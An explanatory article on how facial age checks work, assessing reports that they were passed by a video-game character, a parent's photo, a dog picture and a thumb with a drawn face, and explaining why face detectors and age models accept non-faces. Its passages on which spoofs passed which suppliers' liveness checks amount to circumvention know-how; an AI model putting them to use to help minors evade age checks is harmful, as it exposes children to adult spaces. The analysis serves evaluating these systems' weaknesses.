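# How facial age checks fail on objects, pictures and disguises, and what this shows about biometric classifiers

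## How a face-based age check works, and what has been reported to pass it

Facial age estimation predicts a person's age, or an age band such as 13 to 15, from an image of their face. Unlike face recognition, which matches a face to a particular person, it does not identify anyone. According to *Facial Age Estimation* (Guest, Lievens and colleagues, 2025), early systems used hand-built measurements of wrinkle density, skin texture and facial geometry, and neural networks that learn such features directly from images have since made estimates much more accurate.

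Websites, games and apps use face-based age checks to keep minors out, or to keep children and adults apart. New laws have increased their use. In Britain, the Online Safety Act led the chat platform Discord to introduce face scans in 2025, and since December 2025 Australia has required ten large platforms to remove users under 16, with fines of up to 49.5 million dollars, as NDTV's *Dog Photos, VPNs, Fake IDs* reported. The gaming platform Roblox now requires an age check for chat.

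Users soon began pointing their cameras at things other than their own faces. News outlets and social media have reported age checks accepting a video-game character, a photograph of somebody's mother, a golden retriever and a thumb with a face drawn on it. Some of these reports rest on good evidence, but at least one may describe something that never happened. It helps to know how an age check reaches its decision when judging these reports, because "the AI thought a dog was an adult" could describe several different failures.

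### From the selfie to the verdict

Suppose an app requires proof that a user is over 18, and the user chooses the face scan. The age check is the whole system that then runs, and age estimation is only one part of it. Details differ between suppliers, but the usual order is as follows.

**Capture.** The camera records a still image or a short run of video frames of whatever is in front of it. Discord's *Age Assurance Update FAQ* describes a short "video selfie" that is processed on the user's phone. Roblox users film their faces from several angles with the front camera, according to heise's *Roblox asks users for age verification*. An app can reject a picture at this point for being too dark or blurred, but this tests only image quality, so a sharp photograph of a dog could pass. If the app accepts an uploaded still instead of filming the user live, later stages have much less information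 for telling a person from a picture, because a still contains no movement.

The frames go into a face detector, a model that scores how likely each region of an image is to contain a face and returns the regions that score above a threshold. If no region scores high enough, the check stops and the user sees a message saying that no face is in view. This is normally the only stage designed to establish that a face is present.

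**Landmarks and alignment.** Another model places landmarks on the detected region, such as the eye corners, the nose tip and the edges of the mouth. The software uses them to rotate and scale the region so that the eyes are always in the same position. This produces an aligned crop and a set of points that the software can follow from frame to frame. This stage usually has no way to reject a region that isn't a face. A plain landmark model outputs only coordinates, so it will place eye corners on a region that has no eyes. Some versions also output a confidence value, which helps only if a later step uses it.

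The **liveness check** takes the frames and the moving landmarks and returns a score or a yes-or-no answer for whether a living person is in front of the camera. It is meant to reject reproductions of a person. A passive check examines the image for signs of paper or a screen, while an active one has the user perform a movement. Discord's check in Britain gave instructions such as "close your mouth", according to GamesRadar's *UK's controversial online safety law requires Discord users to scan their face*. Some suppliers run this stage earlier, or alongside the others.

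The age model takes the aligned crop and outputs an age or a set of probabilities over age bands. A basic model outputs an age even when the crop shows a thumb, unless its developers have added an output for images that aren't faces.

In the decision step, a rule takes the estimated age and the liveness result as inputs. It compares the age with a threshold and accepts the user, refuses, or offers another method, such as an identity document. An age estimate of 27 is the same input to the rule whether it was computed from a dog or a man.

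Each stage has a separate job, so if the face detector passes something that is not a face and the liveness check does not reject it, no later stage in this basic design is built to catch the mistake.

According to Discord's FAQ, face scans never leave the user's device and the company receives only an age group. This is good for privacy, but it also means that neither the platform nor its supplier has an image to check when someone claims to have passed with a strange object.

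### Error, threshold and margin

Guest and colleagues distinguish the accuracy of a system's age estimates from the accuracy of the decisions it bases on them. The usual measure for estimates is mean absolute error (MAE), the average gap in years between estimated and true age. For decisions, regulators care most about the false acceptance rate, the share of minors whom the check wrongly accepts as old enough. The two measures are related, but neither can be calculated from the other alone.

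Take five invented users of a site with a legal limit of 18:

| User | True age | Estimated age | Error (years) | Result at threshold 18 | Result at threshold 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 17 | 2 | Refused | Refused |
| B | 16 | 19 | 3 | Accepted, wrongly | Refused |
| C | 17 | 16 | 1 | Refused | Refused |
| D | 19 | 20 | 1 | Accepted | Refused, wrongly |
| E | 25 | 22 | 3 | Accepted | Accepted |

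The errors add up to 10 years over five people, so the MAE is 2 years. With the threshold at the legal limit, one minor in three gets in. The operator can add a three-year safety margin and accept only users whose estimated age is 21 or more. That keeps out user B, but it also turns away user D, who is 19 and legally allowed in, unless he or she can show a passport. British shops accept the same trade-off when they ask anyone who looks under 25 for identification before selling alcohol. Moving the threshold doesn't change the age estimates, so the MAE stays at 2 years.

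Roblox says that outside laboratories have certified the technology it uses, from the identity company Persona, at a mean absolute error (MAE) within 1.4 years for users under 18, according to Biometric Update's *Roblox shows off Persona age estimation as it launches age-based accounts*. Roblox uses the estimate to place users in one of six chat groups, which the Daily Dot's *Roblox users are tricking the age verification process with “old people makeup”* lists as under 9, 9–12, 13–15, 16–17, 18–20 and 21 or over. The 16–17 group spans only two years, so an average error of 1.4 years will put many honest users in the wrong group. Dataconomy reports that a 23-year-old was placed in 16–17 and an 18-year-old in 13–15.

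A higher age threshold protects a site that only has to keep children out, but it is of little use to Roblox, which also has to keep adults away from children. An adult whose estimated age is too low is placed in a chat group with them. Users can chat with their own group and the groups directly above and below it, so someone wrongly placed in the 13–15 group can chat with users aged 9 to 17.

Neither the MAE nor the margin shows whether an age check would reject a thumb. Calculating an error in years requires a true age, and Guest and colleagues describe testing with the faces of people whose ages the testers know. An age check could therefore accept every thumb held up to it and still have a published MAE of 1.4 years. The margin only protects against estimates that are a few years out. NDTV quotes an Australian mother who said that Snapchat's face scan had confirmed her 14-year-old son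 as 23. It is unclear from the story what the camera was pointed at, but if it was the boy's own face, the estimate was nine years too high, and a three-year margin on a limit of 16 would not have stopped him.

### Three kinds of bad input

Wrong inputs to an age check fall into three groups, and each puts the burden on a different stage.

A **non-face** is an image without a human face, such as a picture of a hand, an animal or an object. The face detector should reject it. If it does not, the age model will still estimate an age.

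A **copy of a face** is a print, a photograph on a phone, a video, a mask or a computer-generated character. The face detector is correct to report a face, because the picture contains one or a good likeness of one. The age estimate may also be accurate, as when a photograph of a 45-year-old yields an estimate of 45, which leaves only the liveness check to reject the copy.

An **altered real face** belongs to a living person who has changed how it looks, for instance with makeup or a drawn moustache. The system correctly detects a face and correctly classifies it as live, but its age estimate is wrong.

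Some cases belong to more than one group. A photograph of a dog is both a non-face and a flat picture, so two separate stages of a full age check would have to fail for it to pass. The thumb, by contrast, is alive, solid and covered in skin, so it has none of the paper edges or screen glare that might reveal a photograph. A liveness check built to catch reproductions could work as designed and still accept it.

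A child can also get past the check by having an adult take it. Cruz Condren, a 14-year-old from the Gold Coast, lost his Snapchat account and got it back by having his mother scan her own face, as he told Swan and Gossling (2026) in *Australia banned under-16s from social media*. Every stage of the check may have worked correctly, since the person in front of the camera was a living adult. Dataconomy reports that Roblox admitted some parents had done the check for their children, who then ended up in the 21-or-over group. These cases are easy to confuse with spoofing, because "He used his mum's face" can mean that he showed the camera a photograph, which a liveness check should catch, or that his mother took the check in person, which a liveness check isn't designed to catch.

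### What people say has passed

The oldest case in this group predates the current laws by well over a decade. In 2008 the Japanese press reported that cigarette vending machines with cameras to judge the buyer's age had accepted photographs from magazines. The report is easy to believe, because a machine that only estimates age does not check whether the face is live. For the same reason, it is weak evidence about a phone app that has a liveness check.

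The best-documented modern case involves a video-game character. In April 2025, when Discord was still testing face scans, the security writer Schneier (2025) wrote in *Age Verification Using Facial Scans* that he looked forward to videos of people beating them with disguises. PinkNews' *Users claim Discord’s age verification test can be tricked* (2025) traces the video-game case to a viral X post of 25 July, in which a Discord user shared screenshots of a check that had apparently accepted Sam Porter Bridges, the hero of *Death Stranding*. The character is a detailed likeness of the actor Norman Reedus. The game's photo mode lets players change the character's expression, which supplied the mouth movement that the check required.

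*Reddit and Discord’s UK age verification can be defeated*, an article on the technology site The Verge, describes a first-hand test, which is stronger evidence than a stranger's screenshots. Discord's check, supplied by k-ID, required the user to open and close their mouth. Reddit's check, supplied by Persona, required them to move their face around. Both accepted the character within seconds. The same attempt failed on the social network Bluesky, which used the British company Yoti.

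That failure shows that a check on the market at the time could refuse an image that two others accepted. The test was small, with one writer, one character and no count of attempts. It also covered the services as they were in the summer of 2025, and suppliers change their software. Within those limits, it is good evidence that an on-screen copy of a face passed two deployed age checks, including their active liveness stage.

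The report that a photograph of a mother passed a check is harder to assess. In December 2025, the week the Australian law took effect, the BBC reported the account of a 13-year-old named Isobel, who said Snapchat warned her that she would lose her account, she held a photo of her mother up to the camera, and the app thanked her for verifying her age. Techdirt's *Australia’s Social Media Ban Goes Into Effect* quotes the passage. Isobel had only heard of someone else using Beyoncé's face.

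The industry did not believe it. Biometric Update's *Facial age estimation spoof, VPN bypass claims called into question* collects the objections:

- k-ID, one of Snapchat's suppliers, called the story "extremely improbable", because its technology can spot still images.
- Deepak Tewari, chief executive of Privately, the company that provides k-ID's age estimation, said that its checks use both active and passive liveness detection.
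- Robin Tombs, chief executive of Yoti, pointed out that tests against the international standard for such technology begin with photographs, and that a product must detect all of them to pass the basic level of testing at iBeta, a test laboratory.

Biometric Update also asked whether the BBC had confirmed Isobel's claim, and found that the BBC did not say.

All three companies sell this technology, so their doubts should carry somewhat less weight. The doubts still have some basis, because a still photograph is about the easiest thing for a liveness check to catch, and a check that required a movement should have stopped Isobel's picture. However, less than five months earlier, a k-ID check on Discord had accepted a face on a monitor even though a liveness stage was running. A laboratory pass also applies only to the product the laboratory tested, and a platform may have set it up differently.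 Isobel's story could easily be true, but the evidence is one child's account of one attempt, and the supplier disputes it.

Dataconomy makes a similar claim about Roblox, describing a child who held up a photograph of the singer Kurt Cobain and was classified as an adult. Al Jazeera's *ذكاء اصطناعي مرتبك.. خدع بسيطة تهزم آليات حماية الأطفال في "روبلوكس"*, an Arabic report on simple tricks that defeat Roblox's child protection, credits the magazine Wired with reporting the use of celebrity photographs there. Roblox is a different platform with a different supplier, so these reports cannot confirm what happened on Snapchat, but they add slight support to the general claim.

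A photo of a dog has also been reported to pass an age check, though almost everything written about the case goes back to a few sentences. In the passage that Techdirt quotes, an app asked a teenager named Adams and her friends for a selfie. They used a photo of a golden retriever that they had found on Google, and she said it worked. Techdirt does not name the publication it is quoting. My Privacy Blog (2025), not a strong source, attributes the story to *The Washington Post*. That fits with Rogelberg (2026), *Most Australian teens admit the social media ban isn’t working*, which confirms that the *Post* was interviewing Australian teenagers about the ban that month.

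NDTV later wrote that a user "reportedly" uploaded the photo. Freezenet's *Australia’s Age Verification So Bad, a Golden Retriever Fooled It* quotes Techdirt and treats the claim as settled. My Privacy Blog refers to dogs in the plural and blames a missing "species verification" step. None of these pages adds a fact to what Adams said, so the four articles about the retriever provide only one person's account.

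She also does not name the app or say what age, if any, it returned, and it is unclear whether an age model ever processed the picture. "It worked" could mean that a face detector and an age model both accepted a picture of a dog. It could equally mean that the app took the upload, left the account open, and checked nothing until later or not at all. Only the first would reveal anything about facial age estimation.

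The Australian coverage in general is easy to over-read as evidence that teenagers are beating face checks. Rogelberg cites a survey of 1,050 Australians aged 12 to 15 by the Molly Rose Foundation, a British suicide-prevention charity. More than 60% of those who had accounts before the ban still had access to at least one, which the article presents as a sign that workarounds are succeeding. But about two-thirds of young users also said that the platforms had taken "no action" on their existing accounts, and teenagers whose accounts were never challenged didn't have to pass a face check. Rogelberg's article also mentions a Reddit user who suggests printed mesh masks, while NDTV's says teenagers are buying them, but neither article reports that a mask passed a check.

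### The thumb

The thumb story appears in at least two versions, and they disagree about almost everything except the thumb.

The earliest identifiable account is an Al Jazeera report from late April 2026. It describes a clip on social media in which a user draws a face on a finger and holds it up to the camera, and the system classifies the face as that of a child aged 13 to 15. Al Jazeera identifies the system as Roblox's age check, run by Persona. In a statement to Al Jazeera, Roblox rejected the clip, said the footage was AI-generated, and called Persona a trusted partner.

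The other version comes from the Chinese technology outlet Machine Heart and circulates in English as a condensed repost, *How a Child’s Finger‑Drawn Moustache Fooled AI Age Verification*. It cites an article of 5 May 2026, so it is probably the later of the two. In this version, the platform is Discord. The summary at the top says the thumb obtained "adult access", but the body gives the result as age 13 to 15.

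The two statements contradict each other, and the body is more credible because it agrees with Al Jazeera. The headline appears to merge the thumb with a separate anecdote about a boy who drew on a moustache, and the "adult access" may well be a result of condensing the article. In any case, a verdict of 13 to 15 is not an adult pass. According to Discord's FAQ, only confirmed adults can open age-restricted content, so this verdict would not have unlocked it there.

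On Roblox, a verdict of 13–15 would have let the user talk to children, because that age range is one of the six chat groups. If the person using the thumb was an adult, that is arguably worse than a minor getting into an adult chat room.

Several details suggest that the system in the clip was Roblox's. The age band matches Roblox's. Roblox answered Al Jazeera's questions by defending Persona and, as reported, did not suggest that the clip showed another company's product. Machine Heart also describes an instruction to turn the head left and right, which resembles what heise reports for Roblox and what The Verge's writer met in Persona's check on Reddit. k-ID's check on Discord had required mouth movements instead.

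Roblox is the more likely platform, but the public record is not conclusive. Persona was also a Discord partner for a time, so a Persona screen in an undated clip could have come from either platform. The digital-rights group EFF (2026) reports that in February 2026 Discord postponed the worldwide launch of its age checks and said that Persona, one of its initial partners, "did not meet" its new rule that face scans must stay on the device. Discord also receives an age group from its suppliers, and its FAQ does not say where the groups begin and end.

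Whose system the clip shows affects the explanation for the failure as well as who is to blame. Machine Heart attributes the failure to lightweight models that run on the user's phone, and suggests that the natural tremor of a finger satisfied the liveness check. If the clip shows Persona's system, the explanation about phone-based models may not apply, given what Discord said about Persona and on-device processing. The tremor explanation is a guess that no reported test supports.

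It is also unclear whether the event took place. Roblox has an interest in calling the clip a fake, and Al Jazeera reports no analysis supporting that claim. But a few seconds of convincing phone footage were easy to generate by the spring of 2026, and neither article describes anyone repeating the test. Because only Roblox has assessed the clip, it is weak evidence for any conclusion.

Even a genuine clip would leave most of the important questions unanswered, especially how many attempts were made. Suppose an age check accepts a thumb with a face drawn on it once in 50 tries. If fifty people each try once, there is about a 64% chance that at least one will succeed, and the person who succeeds is the one who posts the video. Viewers see the check accept a thumb, but not that it refuses 98% of such attempts. If thousands of teenagers tried, a far lower acceptance rate would be enough to produce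 the same clip.

A video also doesn't show which settings the check used. The supplier may have loosened its thresholds during a launch to avoid turning away users with poor cameras, as Machine Heart supposes, or tightened them the following week. Different countries and app versions can run different checks. The video may also have been edited. A half-second cut between the scan and the result screen is enough to replace a thumb with a real teenager's face, which would get a result of 13 to 15. The recording ends at the result, so it cannot show whether the account kept that age group. Roblox told The Daily Dot in January 2026 that it had begun testing repeat checks for users whose behaviour does not fit their stated age.

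## Why a face detector accepts objects that are not faces

If the thumb clip is genuine, the face detector failed first, by returning a box around a thumb. A typical face detector has no category for thumbs. It only computes a face score for each region of the image and accepts any region that scores above a threshold.

### From rectangles to candidate boxes

*Robust Real-Time Face Detection* (Viola and Jones, 2004) described a method that made face detection fast enough for live video on an ordinary computer. The method slides a square window over a greyscale picture, first at 24 by 24 pixels and then at larger sizes, and decides at each position whether the window contains a face. One test set contained 507 faces and 75 million windows, or about 148,000 windows for every face. A detector has to reject nearly all of these windows, so even a tiny error rate produces false detections.

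The detector adds up the brightness inside one rectangle of the image, subtracts the brightness of a neighbouring rectangle, and compares the difference with a threshold. The best-known test compares a band across the eyes with a band across the upper cheeks, because the eyes are darker in most faces under most lighting. A 24-by-24-pixel window allows about 160,000 such tests. A learning algorithm picks a small set of them that separates faces from other images.

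No single test is reliable. Viola and Jones report error rates of 10 to 30% for the tests the algorithm picks early, and 40 to 50% for later ones. The detector therefore takes a weighted vote. A test with error rate ε gets the weight log((1 − ε)/ε), and a window passes if the weights of the tests it satisfies add up to at least half of the total.

Suppose a detector combines three tests in a weighted vote, and their error rates are 10%, 20% and 30%. Their weights are 2.197, 1.386 and 0.847, and a window needs half the total, 2.215, to pass. A window that fails the most accurate test but passes the other two scores 2.233, so the detector accepts it. If the most accurate test is the one for the dark band across the eyes, the detector has accepted a window without that band.

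The full detector runs 38 votes in a row, and a window must pass them all. The first vote can discard more than half of the windows while keeping 99% of the faces. If every vote kept only 99%, the detector would lose about a third of all faces, since 0.99³⁸ is about 0.68. Each vote therefore has to be lenient, and the detector relies on the length of the series to remove non-faces. The early votes also save time on empty backgrounds. In *Face Detection on Mobile*, Khabarlak (2022) adapted five detectors to phones and found that those built as a series ran faster on scenes without faces.

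Another type of detector uses edges. The HOG (histograms of oriented gradients) method divides a picture into small cells and records how strongly the brightness changes in each direction within each cell. *Privacy-Preserving Object Detection & Localization Using Distributed Machine Learning* (2020) describes a HOG face detector that examines blocks of 10 by 10 cells. Each block yields 3,100 numbers, and the detector multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a detection score. Here too, a strong match in one part of the block can make up for a missing feature in another.

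Modern detectors learn their features as well as the weights. *BlazeFace* (Bazarevsky, Kartynnik and colleagues, 2019) describes one example, a small neural network that Google built for phone cameras. It has not been confirmed as part of any age check in the news. The version for front cameras takes a frame of 128 by 128 pixels and scores 896 fixed square candidate boxes, two at each position of a 16 by 16 grid and six at each position of an 8 by 8 grid. For each box, the network outputs a face score, corrections to the box's position and size, and six points such as the eye centres and the tip of the nose.

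The software then discards every box that scores below the threshold. Google's *Face landmark detection guide* for app developers gives a default threshold of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Developers can change this setting, and it does not mean that half of the boxes scoring 0.5 contain a face.

A real face usually produces several overlapping boxes that score above the threshold, so a last step reduces them to one. The HOG detector keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes any other that overlaps it by more than 50%. BlazeFace takes a weighted average of the overlapping boxes, which reduced frame-to-frame jitter by 40% on pictures from front cameras. Neither method checks again whether the region contains a face, so if a dozen overlapping boxes around a thumb have passed the threshold, the detector combines them into one box and reports it as a face.

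### False alarms in a ten-second video

A rough calculation shows how the number of decisions matters. Suppose a detector wrongly accepts one non-face box in a million, an invented rate. A ten-second video at 30 frames per second has 300 frames, and each frame has 896 boxes:

0.000001 × 896 × 300 ≈ 0.27 expected false detections per video

If all these decisions were independent, about 24% of videos without a face would contain at least one false detection. At one error in 100,000 boxes, the expected number of false detections per video would rise to 2.7, and 93% of the videos would contain at least one.

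However, the decisions are far from independent, because a ten-second video of a bookshelf is 300 nearly identical pictures. A box that scores 0.2 in the first frame will score about 0.2 in the last. In the extreme case, nothing changes during the video. The chance that a scene triggers any false detection is then at most 896 in a million, or about one in 1,100, but a scene that triggers one does so in all 300 frames. The average is still 0.27 false detections per video. This helps a supplier who tests in ordinary rooms, since most videos will contain no false detection, but it also helps anyone who has found an object that the detector accepts as a face, since the detector will probably keep accepting it from frame to frame.

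A false positive rate of one in a million is an average over whatever the testers filmed, so it is a poor guide to how the detector will treat an object that somebody chose because it resembles a face. If the detector gives a drawn face a score of 0.7 and the threshold is 0.5, it will accept the drawing, even if it reliably rejects ordinary objects such as bookshelves.

Hamilton, Stent and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing Faces in Things*, offer a simple model of how rarely a face arises by accident. They imagine a template with four regions, for two eyes, a nose and a mouth, and an image in which features of these four kinds fall at random. Each kind appears λ times per region on average. A region matches if it contains exactly one feature of the right kind, which has probability λe^(−λ), and none of the three wrong kinds, which has probability e^(−3λ). Multiplying these and requiring all four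 regions to match gives

P = λ⁴e^(−16λ)

This probability is highest when λ is one quarter, at only about 1 in 14,000, because a face with fewer features is incomplete and one with more is lost in clutter. The exact figure depends on the toy model's assumptions, but experiments have also found a peak. Hamilton and colleagues showed people noise images with varying amounts of detail, and the viewers reported the most faces at a medium level. Detectors that the researchers had adapted for the study showed the same pattern on 5,000 noise images.

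A person with a pen doesn't have to rely on a 1 in 14,000 chance, because they can draw marks where a face has its features and leave the rest of the surface plain.

### Why two dots and a line can score high

A detector works on very small pictures. Bazarevsky and colleagues tested their front-camera model on faces that filled more than a fifth of the frame. At the lower end of that range, a face is about 57 pixels across in the reduced image, and an eye may be about 11. In the smallest window that Viola and Jones used, an eye is about five pixels across. At that size, an eye is mostly a dark patch on a lighter background, like a dot of ink. Only the coarse layout of the face remains, with two dark patches side by side, a dark bar below them, and a smooth oval around all three.

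Skin colour may also help a fake pass as a face, but only with some detectors. The Viola-Jones method uses greyscale pictures, so a green oval would work as well as a skin-coloured one of the same brightness. BlazeFace takes colour images, and a network trained on them can learn to associate skin tones with faces.

Low resolution is only part of the explanation, because even 57 pixels show more than two dots and a line. The training data is the other part. Training rewards a network for separating the faces in its collection from the non-faces. If the coarse layout is enough for that, training does little to make the network learn what an eyelid looks like. Course slides from the University of Washington put the training set for the Viola-Jones detector at 5,000 faces and 350 million non-face examples. Even in a set that large, negatives cut from ordinary pictures are mostly wall, foliage,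 clothing and the like. Plain hands appear often in photographs of people, so a detector is likely to learn to reject them. Hands with faces drawn on them are rare, so giving one a high score adds almost nothing to the training loss.

This explanation follows from how detectors work and is plausible for the thumb, but nobody has published the thumb's score. Experiments on other false detections give this explanation some support.

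### What the features leave out

Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues at MIT built a tool called HOGgles to find out why detectors make mistakes that look senseless (*Visualizing Object Detection Features*, 2015). One detector, for example, had found a car in a patch of sea water. HOGgles takes the HOG numbers for such a patch and constructs a natural-looking picture that would produce nearly the same numbers. It uses a pair of trained dictionaries, one of image fragments and one of the matching HOG fragments. It represents the patch's HOG numbers as a mixture of entries from the second dictionary, then mixes the corresponding image fragments in the same proportions.

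An image of sea water looked like a car when it was reconstructed from its HOG features. Reconstructions of highly ranked false alarms for people and chairs also looked like people and chairs, although the original photographs showed things such as cherries and buses. HOG had discarded the information needed to distinguish these things from the detectors' targets.

The researchers tested whether reconstructions preserve what was in the original image. The cars could have come from the software's training on natural pictures, since many different pictures can produce similar HOG numbers. The researchers took 2,000 image windows showing objects of 20 kinds and asked three people to name the object in each reconstruction. People were right 38% of the time with the main reconstruction method and 19% of the time with the standard diagram of HOG features, compared with 5% for guessing. The reconstructions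 therefore carry real information about the objects, although people still failed to identify most of them.

In a second experiment, people did the detector's task. For each of several kinds of object, the researchers collected about 5,000 windows that a HOG-based detector had ranked highly, of which roughly 20% were correct. Twenty-five people judged each window from its reconstruction alone. In most categories they did about as well as the detector or better, though they were slightly worse at finding people, perhaps because humans readily see people in abstract shapes. When they judged the original colour photographs of chairs, they were almost always right. This suggests that much of the detector's error came from the HOG features, since people also struggled when they had only those features.

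Vondrick and colleagues concluded that more training data would probably not remove these false alarms. That is reasonable for HOG, whose features are fixed, but it doesn't carry over to a neural detector, because new training data changes the features too. The study also tested general object detectors, so it gives no false-alarm rate for faces.

### Experiments with face-like objects

People see faces in electrical sockets, wood grain and burnt toast, an effect called pareidolia. Hamilton and colleagues collected about 5,000 web images that produce this effect, marked the "face" in each, and removed pictures containing real human or animal faces. They then ran RetinaFace, a strong neural face detector, on part of the collection. RetinaFace was trained on WIDER FACE, a set of 32,203 photographs with 393,703 labelled human faces.

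The researchers measured average precision, which combines the share of marked faces that a detector finds with the share of its detections that are correct, across all thresholds. A detection counts as correct in this test if it lands on a face-like object. For an age check, a high number is therefore bad. They also gave copies of the detector extra training on different kinds of faces to see what would make it respond more:

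| Extra training | Small network (MobileNet) | Larger network (ResNet50) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | 2.8% |
| More human faces, as a control | 9.8% | 3.6% |
| Animal faces | 16.7% | 15.4% |
| Face-like objects | 33.9% | 27.1% |
| Animal faces and face-like objects | 36.4% | 31.7% |

Detectors trained on human faces mostly ignored the objects, contrary to the popular idea that software will accept anything with two dots and a line. Training on animal faces made detectors accept many more objects, although the animal pictures contained no sockets or toast. A detector that has to find cats, horses and lizards needs a looser definition of a face, and more objects fit it. Using one detector for both pet filters and age checks might therefore make the age checks worse.

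The 7.9% figure is an average precision, not the percentage of objects that pass. Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026) measured something closer to that percentage in *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*. They cropped 4,522 face-like regions from the same collection, and a version of RetinaFace returned at least one face for 51 of them (1.1%). The rate was 2.5% for objects whose "face" people had described as human-like and 0.7% for the rest. It was 1.5% for faces that people found easy to spot and 0.2% for hard ones.

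A closer likeness to a human face helps, but even the human-like objects failed more than 97% of the time. This evidence suggests that someone who holds up a random face-like object will probably be told that no face is in view, and that about one in ninety such objects will work.

None of these percentages applies directly to the reported cases. Most of the pictures show everyday objects, and a face drawn on living skin may score higher than a face in wood grain. The percentages apply even less to the golden retriever, because Hamilton and colleagues deliberately left out real animals. The "animal" and "cartoon" faces in Chen and colleagues' results are objects that reminded people of an animal or a cartoon, so a detector's low score on a socket that resembles a cat is poor evidence of how it would score a photograph of a dog.

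### Landmarks on things without eyes

*Real-time Facial Surface Geometry from Monocular Video on Mobile GPUs* (Kartynnik, Ablavatski and colleagues, 2019) describes a Google landmark model that places 468 points on the region the detector returns. The model takes an aligned crop 128 to 256 pixels on each side and outputs three coordinates for each point.

The network performs regression, meaning that it predicts numbers instead of choosing between categories, and no set of 1,404 numbers means "no face". Kartynnik and colleagues note that it can also complete a face that is partly hidden or runs off the edge of the image. This is useful when hair covers an eyebrow, but the network also supplies positions for facial features when the image contains no face.

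The model can reject a crop only through a separate output, the face flag, which estimates the probability that the crop contains a reasonably well-aligned face. Google's developer guide gives the flag a default threshold of 0.5 and sets a separate threshold for detection, so an object has to pass both. It is hard to tell how much protection the flag adds, because Kartynnik and colleagues give no error rate for it. They do report the accuracy of the points, with an average error of about 4% of the distance between the eyes for the largest version. If both models learned from similar photographs of real faces, they may also make similar mistakes, so an object that passed the first would be more likely to pass the second.

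In video, once the detector has found a face, the software cuts each new crop from the position of the landmarks in the previous frame. It runs the detector again only when the flag falls below its threshold. MediaPipe's *Face Mesh*, the documentation for Google's free toolkit, describes the same arrangement. This saves computing time, but one false detection can start a track that the detector no longer checks. In the calculation above, the detector has up to 300 chances to make that mistake, and the track then continues until the flag falls below its threshold.

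Smoothing can make a false track look more stable than it is. Landmarks jitter slightly from frame to frame, so Kartynnik and colleagues filter each coordinate over time. On a real face, this looks more natural. On an object, where there may be no stable features to track, the filter would also remove some of the jitter that might have revealed the mistake. The smoothed points can then go to a check that requires movement, which receives coordinates labelled "mouth" whether or not there is a mouth.

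These decisions were sensible for the original purpose. The Google papers describe camera effects such as virtual glasses and makeup, and a Google model card for a mobile face detector lists augmented reality and automatic zoom in video calls among its uses. If such an app mistakes a lamp for a face, the result is a misplaced effect, such as virtual glasses on the lamp. A developer who puts the same kind of model in front of an age estimator has to decide again how many false detections are tolerable.

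### Are small on-device models to blame?

Machine Heart blamed the thumb result on lightweight models that run on the user's phone. Some of these models are tiny. Qualcomm's *MediaPipe-Face-Detection* page lists 135,000 parameters, or learned numbers, for the detector and 603,000 for the landmark model. ResNet50, the larger network in the table above, has about 25 million.

The best evidence for the claim is that table's comparison of two versions of RetinaFace. Without extra training, the small version had an average precision of 7.9% on face-like objects and the larger one 2.8%, so the small network responded to them much more readily. Both were trained on the same human faces, so the comparison is fairly clean. But it involves only two networks, and average precision doesn't show how many objects each would accept at the threshold a real app uses. Training data mattered more than size.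 After training on animal faces, the larger network scored 15.4%, about twice the small network's score without extra training.

A smaller model is not necessarily worse at finding faces in ordinary photographs. Bazarevsky and colleagues compared BlazeFace with a slower detector built on a standard mobile network. BlazeFace had the higher average precision, 98.61% against 97.95%, but placed its boxes less precisely. The test used 2,000 images from a private collection and had no separate set of face-like objects, so it does not show how either model would respond to an object such as a thumb.

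Very large models can do worse than small ones on the same objects, at least when the prompt suggests a face. Chen and colleagues also tested models that answer questions about pictures. LLaVA-1.5, with seven billion parameters, labelled as "human" 56% of the face-like objects that people had read as non-human, while RetinaFace detected a face in 0.7% of them. The comparison is a little unfair, because LLaVA had to choose between several kinds of face and "none of the above". When the researchers gave it only the category names, without describing them as faces, the rate fell to about one in ten. Of two other models with about two billion parameters each, Qwen2-VL labelled even patches of plain colour as human, while SmolVLM never did. None of these models is a candidate for a phone's face detector, and newer ones may behave differently, but the results are hard to reconcile with a simple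 rule that bigger models are safer.

Whether a model runs on-device does not determine its size. A phone can run a much larger network than BlazeFace if the user will wait a second, and a company can run a tiny one on its servers. However, limited computing power and battery life push developers towards small models, as Khabarlak points out.

To test whether a detector's small size makes it accept more objects that are not faces, testers would train a small and a large detector on the same pictures. They would set each threshold so that both detectors miss the same share of real faces, say 1%. Otherwise, the small detector could look worse only because its threshold was looser, and tightening it might close the gap but turn away more real users. The testers would then show both detectors the same drawn-on hands, dogs and dolls, many times each, and count the acceptances. If the small detector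 accepted clearly more, size would be a cause. To show that size explains why the thumb passed, they would also have to put the larger detector into the age check that failed, leave everything else unchanged, and find that the thumb no longer passed.

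## Why an age model gives an age to any image

A basic age model given a cropped image of a thumb will still return an age, because every value it can output is an age or an age band. Whether the result is 14 or 35 depends on the model's design, the ages in its training data, and how the network responds to images unlike any it was trained on.

### How the main designs produce an age

An age model first converts the crop into a list of learned numbers called features, which may reflect traits such as skin texture or jaw shape. A final layer then turns the features into an age. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Age Estimation*, Paplhám and Franc (2023) estimate that about 70% of proposed methods change only this final layer or the loss, the formula that scores errors during training.

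The simplest design is direct regression, which has a single output. It multiplies each feature h by a learned weight w, adds up the results, and adds a constant b:

estimated age = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

Training usually adjusts the weights and the constant to make the squared errors as small as possible. Squaring makes an error of 20 years count 400 times as much as an error of one year. According to *Deep expectation of real and apparent age from a single image* (Rothe, Timofte and Van Gool, 2016), such large errors make training unstable.

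Their own system treats age estimation as a choice between categories. Rothe, Timofte and Van Gool (2015), in *DEX*, describe a network with 101 outputs, one for each age from 0 to 100. The network gives each age i a score zᵢ, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₀) + e^(z₁) + … + e^(z₁₀₀))

The system then multiplies each age by its probability and adds up the results, which gives the expected value:

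estimated age = 0 × p₀ + 1 × p₁ + 2 × p₂ + … + 100 × p₁₀₀

DEX won a 2015 competition, with 115 registered teams, to predict how old people look to others. On the competition's validation images, estimating age as the expected value gave a mean absolute error of 3.22 years, compared with 3.35 for choosing the most probable age and 3.53 for direct regression. These networks were also trained on about 260,000 pictures of celebrities, and without that training direct regression did best.

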